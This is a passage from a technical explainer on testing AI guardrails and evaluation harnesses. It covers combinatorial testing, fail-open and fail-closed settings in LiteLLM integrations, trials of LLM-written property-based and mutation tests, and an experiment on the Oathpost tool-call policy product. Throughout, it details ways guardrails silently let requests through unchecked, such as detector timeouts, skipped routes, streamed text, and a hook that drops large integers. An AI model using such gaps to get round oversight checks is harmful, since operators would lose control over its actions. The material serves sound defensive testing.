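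NIST explains that, for n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t settings grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n. Increasing the number of switches from 34 to 68 would therefore add only about 20% to the number of tests, while increasing the values per setting from two to four would multiply the number of three-way tests by about eight. NIST advises testers to keep each setting below about ten values. For a guardrail's confidence threshold, three values might be enough: one just below the confidence of a test detection, one equal to it and one just above.

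Random configurations are easier to generate than a covering array, but it takes more of them to cover the same combinations of values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of ten settings with four values each. A covering array includes every three-way combination in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

### How many settings interact in real failures

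A covering array is certain to trigger a fault only if the fault needs no more than t conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA data-management system to find out how many conditions real failures need. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, 67% of the failures needed only one condition, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three.

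Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also reviewed earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw depended on four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, no failure depended on more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Pairwise testing may still miss 10–40% of bugs or more, so *Practical Combinatorial Testing* recommends higher values of t for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

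None of these systems was a guardrail or an evaluation harness. The closest to an AI tool in the review was Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft. Pairwise testing found over 80% of the bugs that made it produce a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. That study did not test combinations of three or more conditions, so it is unclear how many conditions were needed to trigger the other bugs.

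The studies also cover only failures that someone noticed and described. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail for researchers to count the conditions. A fault that needs seven conditions seldom causes a failure, so it is less likely to appear in such records. This bias is probably worse for safety tooling, because many of its failures are silent.

The conditions in these studies include input data as well as settings, and harness faults can also depend on both. For example, a covering array could include the setting that makes Hugging Face's IoU metric ignore the background, but the tests would reveal the inflated scores only if the predictions wrongly marked some of that background.

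Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Many monitors work this way. Ferrando's monitor, for example, permits a repair only within six steps of an approval, so testers have to vary the order and timing of events as well as the settings.

Tests that include a live model need repeated runs because their results vary randomly. With 32 runs per configuration, which is enough to detect a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 60%, testing 85 configurations would require 2,720 runs for each scenario. If a test concerns only the surrounding software, fixed stand-ins for the model and the classifier make the repeated runs unnecessary.

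### Configuration fuzzing

A covering array lists its configurations in advance. In 2010, Huning Dai, Christian Murphy and Gail Kaiser proposed configuration fuzzing, which changes the configuration while a program runs in its normal environment. It was designed to find security vulnerabilities that appear only when certain settings, inputs and runtime conditions occur together. At chosen points, it copies the running process and changes some settings in the copy, so the user's session is unaffected. It then checks security invariants, which are rules that should hold under every configuration and whose violation indicates a vulnerability.

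This method improves on a laboratory test by trying the new settings on real inputs, in a program that has already been running for some time. However, random changes are not guaranteed to cover every pair or trio of values. A program may also read some settings only when it starts, so changing them later either has no effect or creates a mixture that no operator would ever have. The method predates guardrails for language models, so the original work provides no evidence of how well it would find faults in guardrails.

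The hardest part of testing a guardrail is choosing the invariants. A good rule is that the gateway must check each request, refuse it, or record that it went through unchecked. The unchecked routes in API7's gateway, which handle file uploads and downloads, would break this rule. Requiring that no unchecked request reach the model would be too strict, because some operators deliberately choose to fail open.

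A random configuration might switch off the filter that removes personal data, so during testing the copied process should send its requests to a stand-in for the model instead of to an outside company.

### Faults in COMET and TriviaQA

One of the harness faults that Zhao and colleagues describe is in COMET, which uses trained models to score translations. COMET accepted a valid value for one of its settings, but two of its model classes never passed it on, so the software used the default.

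This fault occurs only when an affected model class is combined with a non-default value for the setting. Pairwise testing would include that combination if the tester lists at least one non-default value, but a test that only checks for crashes would still pass. A better oracle would compare the value at the point where the model uses it with the value the user chose. A property-based test could apply this check to every model class and every valid value.

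Checking that the scores change when the setting changes would be simpler but less reliable, because some settings affect only speed or memory use, and others may affect too few translations to change the scores in a small test.

Mutation testing can also expose test suites that only use a setting's default value. For a model class that handles the setting correctly, one mutant would delete the code that passes the value on. If every test uses the default, the mutant survives, which shows that the tests would not detect the COMET fault.

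The TriviaQA fault involved the choice of inference backend, the software that loads a model and generates its answers. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, Meta's open model Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 through one backend and 0.070 through another. Chance can't explain this gap, because the standard error of a score of 0.615 would be about 0.015 even with only 1,000 questions.

Anyone who had used only the second backend might have concluded that the model was bad at trivia. Running both makes the problem obvious, because the choice of backend should hardly affect the score. Backends may round numbers differently, so an automated comparison has to allow small differences. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would easily catch this fault but miss one that lowered scores by 0.01.

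Comparing the generated answers question by question is more sensitive and helps locate the fault. If the answers match but the scores differ, the problem is in the scoring. If the answers differ, testers can look at how each backend prepares the prompt, chooses words and decides when to stop.

Two backends that agree on one task may disagree on another. Harnesses can score multiple-choice questions from the probability a model gives each option, without generating text. A backend that cuts answers short could pass a comparison on those questions and still fail on TriviaQA, where the model has to generate its answers. Testers should therefore include the type of task among the settings they combine.

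### Settings for a guardrail's own failure

Guardrail products also have settings for what happens when the guardrail itself fails. In February 2026, LiteLLM added an explicit choice between failing open and failing closed when it can't reach a guardrail. Some of its integrations have a similar setting under another name, such as `fallback_on_error` in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, which describes a guardrail from Palo Alto Networks, and `block_on_error` in the instructions for PromptGuard. Both integrations fail closed by default.

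These settings may not cover every failure. With Prisma AIRS, LiteLLM applies the operator's setting to timeouts and network errors, but it always blocks the request if the guardrail service rejects the access key. A tester who simulated an outage by entering a wrong key would see requests blocked even with the guardrail set to fail open.

Fiddler's integration with LiteLLM has three settings for different kinds of failure:

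| Setting | Failures covered | Value that lets requests through |
|---|---|---|
| `unreachable_fallback` in LiteLLM | Network errors and server errors 502, 503 and 504 | `fail_open` |
| `fail_on_error` in LiteLLM | Any failed call to Fiddler, including malformed replies | `false` |
| `failure_mode` in Fiddler | Detector timeouts, detector errors and text over the length limit | `open` |

By default, a request is blocked if LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler but goes through if Fiddler's detector fails. Fiddler keeps the second default for backward compatibility and advises security-sensitive users to change it. An operator who kept both defaults and tested only by disconnecting Fiddler would see the request refused and might conclude that the guardrail always fails closed. If the detector later timed out, requests would go through unchecked. LiteLLM could not detect the problem because Fiddler's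 reply would look like an ordinary approval.

Setting `fail_on_error` to `false` lets requests through during an outage even if `unreachable_fallback` is set to fail closed. Requests that Fiddler has judged unacceptable are still blocked, because the setting cannot override a verdict.

When Fiddler's software hits an unexpected exception, whether the request gets through depends on two settings. If `failure_mode` is `open`, Fiddler returns a server error, and LiteLLM then lets the request through only if `fail_on_error` is `false`. A tester who started from the strictest values and changed one setting at a time would never see the request get through. The three settings have only eight configurations. Testing each one with an outage, a malformed reply, a detector timeout and an unexpected exception takes 32 tests, so a covering array is unnecessary.

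Test results also depend on the LiteLLM version. Versions before 1.91.0 ignore `fail_on_error`, so tests with `true` and `false` would give the same result. Documentation is not always reliable about such changes. Fiddler now gives 1.87.0 as the first version to return the correct error code for a blocked request, but an older copy of the same page gives 1.88.0. Operators can avoid relying on either number by testing the version they use.

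Another gap depended on the version, the request format and the location of the data. Before version 1.103.0, LiteLLM did not send Fiddler the details of past tool calls when a request used Anthropic's format, so Fiddler could not check them before the model call. It could check the same details in OpenAI's format. Pairwise tests could miss this gap because it appears only when three conditions occur together. A metamorphic test could convert one conversation between the two formats and check that Fiddler gives both the same verdict. The same test would also work for formats added later.

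Changing one check can also switch off another. Fiddler can look for personal data and for secrets such as passwords. If the configuration mentions either check, only those it explicitly enables will run. An operator who adds a threshold for personal data therefore also has to enable the check for secrets, or it won't run. A property-based test could generate valid changes to one check and confirm that the other still catches a fake password or address.

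Streaming creates a different problem for checks that run after the model call. By default, LiteLLM streams a response to the user as the model produces it. If Fiddler then blocks the response, the user has already received the full text, and LiteLLM can only add an error at the end. A test that checks only for the error would pass, so the test also has to check the text that arrived before the error.

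LiteLLM has a setting that withholds text until a guardrail has checked it, but this does not yet work properly with Fiddler. In Fiddler's own testing, the setting hid the sensitive text but also cut the response short and ended the connection with an error. Fiddler recommends turning streaming off for reliable enforcement.

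## Field trials of property-based and mutation testing

A test written after a bug is found will usually catch that bug. Trials on real code are harder to pass because nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, and the software's developers can reject mistaken reports. Most published trials used general-purpose software rather than guardrails or evaluation harnesses. In many, a language model wrote the tests, which saves labour but produces false alarms when the model is wrong about what the code should do.

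### An agent that searches Python packages for bugs

In early attempts, a model wrote tests from a function's documentation but could not run them. The best model in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation of 40 Python functions.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, instead used an agent that could read a whole package and run its own tests. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it writes its tests with Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python. It works in six steps:

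1. It determines whether its target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. It reads the target's documentation and source code.
3. It proposes properties that the code claims to have, based on its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. It also checks which inputs the callers can supply.
4. It writes a Hypothesis test for each of the most promising properties.
5. It runs the tests. If one fails, the agent decides whether the cause is a real bug or a false alarm, and after a false alarm it returns to step 4. If a test passes, the agent checks that the test is meaningful.
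6. It writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a patch.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages, including 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. A language model scored all the reports, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the highest-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be real bugs (95% confidence interval 42–70%) and 32% to be real bugs worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases (κ = 0.31), so the distinction between a bug and a false alarm was unclear. With a revised scoring guide, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those were real bugs.

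The researchers estimate a cost of $9.93 per real bug, but this assumes that 56% of all 984 reports are real bugs, as in the sample. If the lowest-scoring fifth of reports contained no real bugs, the overall share would be 45% and each real bug would cost about $12.40.

The researchers chose five bugs to report to maintainers, who merged three patches. One fixed NumPy, a numerical library, which sometimes returned negative random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values. Another fixed a function in an Amazon toolkit that should split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk repeatedly. The third added a missing parenthesis to a colour code in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library. The researchers also submitted a patch for a function that gave every list the same hash. The fifth report concerned a function that sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday. The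 maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar, but agreed that it was confusing.

The Amazon chunk bug resembles the fault in NeMo Guardrails that repeatedly sent the first chunk of a streamed response to some checks. The agent exposed the Amazon bug by requiring that the chunks join up into the original. Testing the same property on the text that a stand-in check receives would have exposed the NeMo fault.

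### Stronger properties with PROBE

A property-based test can be valid and still accept wrong code. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a system called PROBE. PROBE works out from the source code which inputs a function accepts, then looks for related functions whose results should be consistent with each other, such as an encoder and its decoder. One model writes a test, and a second model tries to write a wrong version of the function that passes it.

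Suppose the test checks only that a sorting function's output is in order. The second model could submit a function that turns every list into 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is in effect a mutant designed to survive the test. The first model would then have to add a property that rules this out, such as requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

PROBE's tests killed 78% of 695 mutants across 82 functions, while tests that the same model wrote without PROBE killed 68%. Leaving out the wrong versions lowered the mutation score by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The mutation score favours PROBE because PROBE strengthens its tests against small changes to the code, so its results on real bugs are more informative.

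Li and colleagues ran PROBE on eight modules of Python's standard library and 13 other packages, checked its reports by hand, and filed 56 issues. Developers confirmed 45 new bugs and merged 32 fixes. They resolved five of the confirmed issues by changing the documentation instead of the code. In one bug, a cryptography library wrote a certificate name as text that it could not read back.

Documentation can also mislead the model. One function in the algebra package SymPy sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and x² and x³ belong to the same class. Because the documentation describes the function as returning "<" if a < b, PROBE incorrectly inferred that it would rank x² below x³.

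### False alarms at different stages

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the agent from Maaz and colleagues with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs. These included databases, compilers, and the inference engines vLLM and SGLang, which run language models.

The agent's finished tests produced 627 distinct failures when run on many generated inputs. To measure false alarms, two researchers examined 30 of these failures and judged nine to be real bugs. In a separate search for bugs to report, a language model discarded likely false alarms, and a researcher read and reproduced each remaining candidate before filing it. Developers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports, rejected three and not yet decided on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

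| Trial | Sample | Judges | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naziri and colleagues | 30 raw test failures | Researchers | 30% |
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 agent reports, none from the lowest-scoring fifth | Researchers | 56% |
| Maaz and colleagues | 21 agent reports with full marks | Researchers | 86% |
| Li and colleagues | 56 reports that passed a manual check | Developers | 80% |
| Naziri and colleagues | 180 reports that passed a manual check | Developers | 61%, with 38% undecided |

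The share of real bugs mostly rises with the amount of screening, so these figures do not show that one tool is more accurate than another. A developer who runs such an agent on a guardrail library and reads all its output should expect about half of the reports, and most of the raw test failures, to be false alarms.

### Bugs in the engines that run models

The vLLM and SGLang results are the closest to safety tooling, because harnesses use such engines to generate a model's answers. The choice of engine can greatly affect scores, as it did on TriviaQA.

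The agent tested metamorphic relations, for example that a response does not depend on whether it is streamed or on what other requests the engine is handling. It also tested that the engine applies any fine-tuned weights it accepts. If an engine ignored them, an evaluator could unknowingly measure the original model.

Naziri and colleagues filed 66 reports about the two engines. Developers confirmed 44 and rejected one, but 36 of the confirmed bugs were duplicates, so only eight were new. The duplicates could not have come from the model's training data, because the researchers counted only bugs first reported publicly after its training cutoff. The many duplicates suggest that the tests find bugs that also affect or interest other people.

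Across all ten programs, only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss. But on the two compilers, a specialised fuzzer of this kind, MetaMut, found 23 crashes, while the agent found four others.

The agent took most of its properties from documentation, but for the inference engines it took 38% from code. Properties from code are riskier because they can repeat the code's mistakes. For example, if a guardrail's code wrongly treats "true" as permission, an agent might conclude that this is the intended behavior.

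### Bugs that generated tests miss

Bug reports do not show how many bugs a tester missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule but passed the library's existing tests, and ordinary random inputs rarely triggered most of them. An agent received credit for a bug if one of its tests failed with the bug present and passed once the harness removed the bug.

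Eight models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs when told to write property-based tests, and between 31% and 77% when told only to write tests that fail. Asking for property-based tests helped six models, in one case by 24.5 percentage points, and seemed to hurt two. Only four of the gains were clearly larger than chance variation. All eight models date from February 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The bugs are harder than average because Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned any problem in which two reference models both found every bug.

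In a sample of failures under the property-based instructions, 31% occurred because the agent told Hypothesis to skip inputs, including those needed to trigger the bug. In another 31%, the agent gave the generator the wrong range. Naziri and colleagues observed a similar problem with a PyTorch function, where the agent found and reported a failure but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. They recommend that such agents record which inputs they exclude.

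Skipping inputs reduces false alarms, but it can remove the cases that matter most. For example, a guardrail test that skips every message the classifier cannot process never checks whether the gateway blocks those messages or lets them through.

PBT-Bench's own harness also had a fault. It left backup files where agents could read them, which affected 8% of the runs and could have revealed where the bugs were. Jing and colleagues fixed the harness and repeated those runs, and the share of bugs found did not change significantly.

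Some bugs are hard to catch because a program's output does not show the relevant behaviour. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, which runs scheduled jobs. Its configuration file contains both settings and jobs, but its output does not show how it interpreted a particular line. The agent worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum, before the line in question, so that cronie reported an error only if it read the line as another setting.

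Guardrails have the same problem, because a harmless message looks the same whether the guardrail approved it or never checked it. A tester therefore needs a reliable log, or a stand-in classifier that counts how often the gateway calls it.

### Property-based tests and unit tests

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on 40 projects. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

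This figure compares individual tests, not whole test suites or hours of work. In a project with 50 unit tests for every property-based test, the two groups could catch the same number of mutants. A unit test typically tries one input, while a Hypothesis test tries 100 by default. The extra inputs probably don't explain the whole difference, since 76% of the mutants that Ravi and Coblenz detected were caught within the first 20 inputs.

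Property-based tests that looked for exceptions, checked types, or checked that a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective at catching mutants as other kinds. This is surprising because PROBE instructs the model to avoid type checks and tests for crashes, which Li and colleagues consider trivial. One possible explanation is that many mutants make a program crash or return the wrong type of value, so even a simple test catches them if it runs enough code. A guardrail mutant that returns "allow" instead of "block" neither crashes nor returns the wrong type, so catching it requires a property about the verdict.

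### Programs that had already passed a benchmark

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's program with a small set of unit tests. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues present X-PBT, which adds property-based tests generated by language models. They applied it to programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Of these programs, 2.8–15.3% failed a property-based test, depending on the model and benchmark. Even among MBPP+ programs that had also passed a private set of tests, 3.6–7.4% failed a property-based test.

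These rates only approximate the share of programs that are faulty, because a generated test can be wrong too. Holloway and colleagues had the models test one another's programs and found that the rates did not come from models favouring their own work. That comparison would not detect cases where all the models misread the problem in the same way.

A manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Such bugs can make a benchmark accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. BenchGuard looks for the same kind of bug by having a model read a task's files, while X-PBT finds it by running code on generated inputs.

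Older models did worse in *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), which applied property-based tests to programs generated by StarCoder and CodeLlama. Between 18% and 23% of the programs failed outright, and another 30–32% satisfied only some of the properties. These rates are not directly comparable with those of X-PBT, because X-PBT started from programs that had passed their unit tests.

### Meta's privacy mutants

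Property-based testing can find bugs that are already in the code. Meta has used mutation testing for a different purpose, which is to stop future changes from introducing privacy bugs. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which they applied in late 2024 to 10,795 classes (units of code) from products such as Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It uses one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, in three steps:

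1. The model receives a class, its existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests.
2. The model compares the mutant with the original and decides whether the two always behave alike. ACH discards the mutant if they do.
3. The model writes a new test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test to confirm both, and repeats it to make sure that it passes consistently on the original.

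The first step produced 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. But 2,246 of those were identical to the original code and so simulated no privacy bug. The model classified another 1,016 as equivalent to the original and returned no answer for 1,173. From the remaining 4,660, ACH produced 571 tests, or about one for every eight mutants.

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage. A system that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them, even though each catches a fault that no earlier test caught.

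Foster and colleagues checked the second step by inspecting 381 mutants themselves, 36% of which were equivalent. With "unsure" counted as "equivalent", the model was right in 79% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. In many cases the first step had added only a comment about a bug, which misled the model in the second step. Deleting these comments and automatically discarding identical code raised the figures to 95% and 96%. Engineers never saw the remaining mistakes, because ACH proposes a test only after the test has killed its mutant.

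In December 2024, engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy:

| Related to privacy? | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Definitely | 9% |
| Possibly | 27% |
| Don't know | 7% |
| Possibly not | 20% |
| Definitely not | 37% |

Engineers therefore accepted many tests that had little to do with privacy, usually because the tests covered new code or an awkward special case. Acceptance also depended on the team. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp's about 56%, although WhatsApp's engineers rated slightly more of them as relevant to privacy.

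The acceptance rate does not show how many real privacy bugs the tests will catch. ACH also can't find existing bugs, because every new test has to pass on the current code. If that code is wrong, a new test may even fail when someone fixes it.

The method would transfer easily to guardrails because it starts from a description of a past bug. A developer could describe the LiteLLM fault in which guardrails attached to a model skipped ordinary responses, then ask for similar faults on other routes through the gateway.

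### Tests aimed at surviving mutants

Otterson measured how much a test suite improves when a model can see which mutants the suite missed. One model writes tests for a Python module, and a conventional mutation tool lists the mutants that survive. A second model, called the critic, then writes tests to kill them. The process ends after four rounds, or after two rounds in a row without a new kill. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the original code.

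In the first experiment, this process killed 105 mutants that a single round of test writing had missed, and it missed none that the single round had killed. Luck in the initial test suites could explain some of this, so the second experiment, which used five frozen suites for each of four modules, is better evidence. When both models were Claude Sonnet 5, the critic killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants (95% confidence interval 59–94%). Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%.

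The average was about 18 percentage points higher with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic. However, 59% of the additional kills came from a single run in which Claude's reply hit the output limit, so this does not establish that a critic from a different company is better.

A test suite can pass without running the code it is meant to test. For the module with the weakest existing tests, the suite killed none of 255 mutants because no test loaded the module. One round of new tests killed 62.

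Otterson also found several silent failures in the measuring software. In one, a crash looked like a valid result in which every mutant had survived. In another, a configuration error kept newly written tests from running. These two faults invalidated several paid runs. Of the $11.05 spent on the first experiment, only $4.23 went to valid runs.

The output limit that gave the second company's model a false advantage was harder to detect because it caused no crash. The software recorded the cut-off replies as rejected tests, with a plausible reason. No automated check caught this, and it was found only during a review of the finished analysis, which examined why those rounds had failed. After Otterson corrected the fault and repeated the affected runs where possible, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

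Two of Otterson's repairs would be useful in any mutation testing of safety tools. One is a trial run with a mutant that a working setup is certain to kill, which shows whether new tests run at all. The other is an explicit error whenever a reply reaches the output limit. This error occurred three times in the second experiment, so replies were still reaching the limit, but the problem was no longer mistaken for a weak result.

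### Results for guardrails and harnesses

Developers of AI safety tools rarely publish results from mutation or property-based testing of their own code. One exception is a guardrail package for Laravel, a PHP web framework. The package's documentation describes mutation tests of its checks. There appear to be no published mutation scores or field trials of property-based testing for NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, Inspect or LM Eval. Their developers may use these methods without publishing the results.

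Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the comparison by Naziri and colleagues, the agent cost about $2.20 in model fees per program feature tested, so testing 100 features of a guardrail library would cost about $220. Sorting real bugs from false alarms would probably cost more, because it takes the time of someone who knows how the library should behave.

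## An experiment with one policy enforced at four points

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, the developer Shaw (2026) reports detailed tests of Oathpost, a guardrail product that checks an agent's tool calls against an operator's policy before they run. A company might check some calls inside an agent's code and others on its network, and would expect the same decision in both places. Shaw tested for this consistency by combining differential testing, generated inputs, fault injection and mutation testing, and published the mutation results.

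### The path of a tool call

Oathpost can intercept a call at four points. One of them is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Interception point | Location | Information it receives | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Around each tool function in the agent's own code | All arguments, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
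| MCP gateway | Between the agent and a tool server | Tool name and arguments | 91.8 ms |
| Web proxy | On the agent's network path | Destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| Hook | In a coding agent, before each tool call | Tool name and input, sometimes with a file path or web address | 43.9 ms |

All four send their requests to one service, the policy decision point. Shaw's example is a research assistant that searches company filings, under a policy that allows at most 100 results per search. If the assistant asks for 500, the call goes through these steps:

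1. The interception point holds the call and sends the decision point a description of it, including the agent's role, the tool and the arguments.
2. Two policy engines evaluate every rule separately. One is a Python program. The other is Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine, running a separate set of rules.
3. The decision point compares the rules that failed in each engine. If the two lists differ, it returns an error and no decision. Here both engines find that the call breaks the limit on results, so the decision is to deny it.
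4. The decision point records the decision in an audit log. Each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.
5. The interception point receives the decision and refuses the call.

The last step depends on the role's mode. In enforce mode, a denial stops the call. In observe mode, Oathpost records the denial but lets the call run, so operators can try out a policy without disrupting work. Each role also has a fail mode, open or closed. The default is to fail open and raise an alert, even for roles in enforce mode.

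### Comparing the four points

Oathpost comes with a test suite that sends the same case through each interception point. The wrapper's request serves as the baseline. For every case c that another interception point m can carry, the suite requires

outcome of c at m = outcome of c at the wrapper

The outcome has eight fields, including the decision, the verdict on every rule and what actually happened to the call. The suite also records the messages between the interception point and the decision point, and uses a stand-in tool that records whether it ran. The suite can therefore check that the decision point received what the caller supplied, that the interception point enforced the decision, and that the audit log contains exactly one matching entry.

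The suite's 186 authored cases revealed no differences. Shaw then generated 1,360 more, using values that programs often handle inconsistently, such as huge numbers, look-alike letters and unusual spellings of network addresses. Of these, 784 vary the destination, 324 vary who is making the call and on whose behalf, and 203 vary the arguments. The rest vary tool names and the number of recent calls. The generated cases have no expected decision and test only whether the interception points and the engines agree.

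With both sets of cases, each run made 1,865 comparisons with the wrapper: 345 for the MCP gateway, 1,173 for the proxy and 347 for the hook. All the outcomes and audit entries matched. Three runs gave identical results.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks from the number of comparisons, because all four interception points use the same decision point and should get the same answer to the same request. The comparisons mainly test whether each interception point translates the call correctly and acts on the answer.

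### The large-integer fault

Five generated cases produced no decision at the hook, so they are not among the 1,865 comparisons. Each requested a result count with a magnitude of at least 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. At the other three interception points, the decision point denied the call and recorded the denial, but the hook never contacted the decision point.

The cause was the hook's size check, which rejects inputs larger than 4 MiB. The hook measures an input by writing it out in a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data. The software package it uses for this follows *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, a standard that gives data one fixed form so that programs can hash and sign it reliably. The package rejects integers below −(2⁵³ − 1) or above 2⁵³ − 1.

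That range comes from the 64-bit floating-point format that many programs use to store numbers. The format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, for example, and rounds it to a neighbouring value. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) therefore warns senders not to rely on receivers to read larger integers exactly, and recommends sending them as text.

The hook treated every error from the package as a sign that the input was too large. It relied on the decision point refusing such input too, but the decision point accepts these integers and applies the policy to them.

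Shaw then tested the hook on its own, with a stand-in decision point that would deny every call:

| Number of results requested | Session that fails closed | Session that fails open |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ − 1 | Denied, with a record | Denied, with a record |
| 2⁵³, 2⁶³ or 10³⁰ | Refused, with no record of a decision | No verdict, and a counter of missing records goes up |

Failing closed is safe here, but it gives the wrong reason and can block legitimate calls, such as one containing a long numerical identifier. If the session fails open, Oathpost does not stop the call, and the coding agent's own permission system decides whether it runs. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code hook that returns nothing has not approved the call, which continues through the normal permission process, where a user might still refuse it. Shaw did not test the hook with a real coding agent, so the study does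 not show a forbidden call running.

Roles in enforce mode fail open by default, so an operator could easily have the weaker setting without realising it. The hook also misleadingly reported that observe mode had let the call run, even when the role was in enforce mode. Shaw advises operators to make every enforcing role fail closed and to monitor the counter of missing records. The hook's code could also distinguish inputs that are too large from those the package cannot write out, and send the latter to the decision point.

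The authored cases missed the fault because none contained such a large integer. Oathpost had a separate test for large integers, but it covered only the wrapper and the proxy, which both handle them correctly. The fault occurs only when the hook handles a large integer, so a pairwise test of argument values and interception points would have caught it. Only 37 of the 1,360 generated cases vary the number of results, so the choice of values mattered more than the number of cases.

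### Calls that an interception point could not carry

The decision point could evaluate 1,540 of the 1,546 cases, but the hook could not represent 1,188 of them (77%), the MCP gateway 1,195 (78%) and the proxy 367 (24%). A web request, for instance, has no field for the chain of people or agents on whose behalf a call is made. The suite records a reason for each such case and never counts it as agreement.

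Many of these gaps come from the test setup. The suite presents every tool to the hook as an MCP tool, so the hook never receives the file paths and web addresses that accompany a coding agent's own tools. Based on the source code, Shaw attributes 857 of the hook's missing cases and 878 of the gateway's to setup choices like this. If that is right, a better setup could let both carry about 79% of the cases. For now, the tests provide almost no evidence of how the hook and the gateway enforce rules on destinations, because each carried only three of the 859 cases in that group.

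Missing destinations can also matter in real use. If a request has none, the decision point marks the destination rules as "not applicable", and they do not block the call. An operator who lists permitted websites but runs an MCP gateway that sends no destinations gets no protection from the list. Two authored cases expect this behaviour, so the tests pass. The audit log shows that the rules did not apply, but operators would be safer sending a forbidden destination through every interception point they use and checking that Oathpost blocks it.

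Shaw's study also assumes that calls pass through an interception point. *guardscope* (2026) describes a way to test that assumption. The method predicts from a control's source code which of an agent's 15 action paths the control can check. It then runs a fixed set of tasks and compares the control's records with the operating system kernel's records to find actions that bypassed the control.

### Faults planted in the interception points

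To find out how good the tests were, Shaw planted ten types of fault, one at a time, in the MCP gateway, the proxy and the hook, for 30 runs in total. Four types corrupted the exchange with the decision point or the response to its answer, for example by dropping the arguments or forwarding a denied call. The other six altered the result the interception point reported. The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of a case and a fault in which the fault could make a difference, and flagged nothing in a control run without faults.

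This perfect result is partly due to the choice of faults. The six faults in the reported result account for 1,836 of the 2,660 combinations, and each changes a field that the suite compares directly. All ten fault types also came from the suite's own self-test, so its developer had already designed it to catch them.

For dropped arguments, comparing outcomes caught only 120 of 217 cases. The other 97 showed up only when the suite compared the request that reached the decision point with what the caller had supplied. Dropping the destination changed the outcome in 46 of 131 cases, while comparing the requests caught all 131.

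Suppose a faulty proxy drops every argument, and an agent asks for 20 search results. The policy would allow the call with or without the number, so the decision looks right. If the agent later asks for 500, the missing number could let the call through. Comparing the requests reveals the fault on the first call, before the lost argument affects a decision.

Comparing outcomes would still have revealed this fault in 120 other cases. Checking the request is most useful when an interception point loses data that doesn't affect the decision in any test case. It would also have caught the LiteLLM fault that labelled model responses as inputs when sending them to Amazon Bedrock.

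Shaw also made 149 mutants of the interception points' source code and ran the authored cases on them:

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| No decision, usually because a required field was missing | 55 |
| A decision, rule verdict or action changed | 13 |
| Only the check of requests and records noticed | 8 |
| Survived | 73 |

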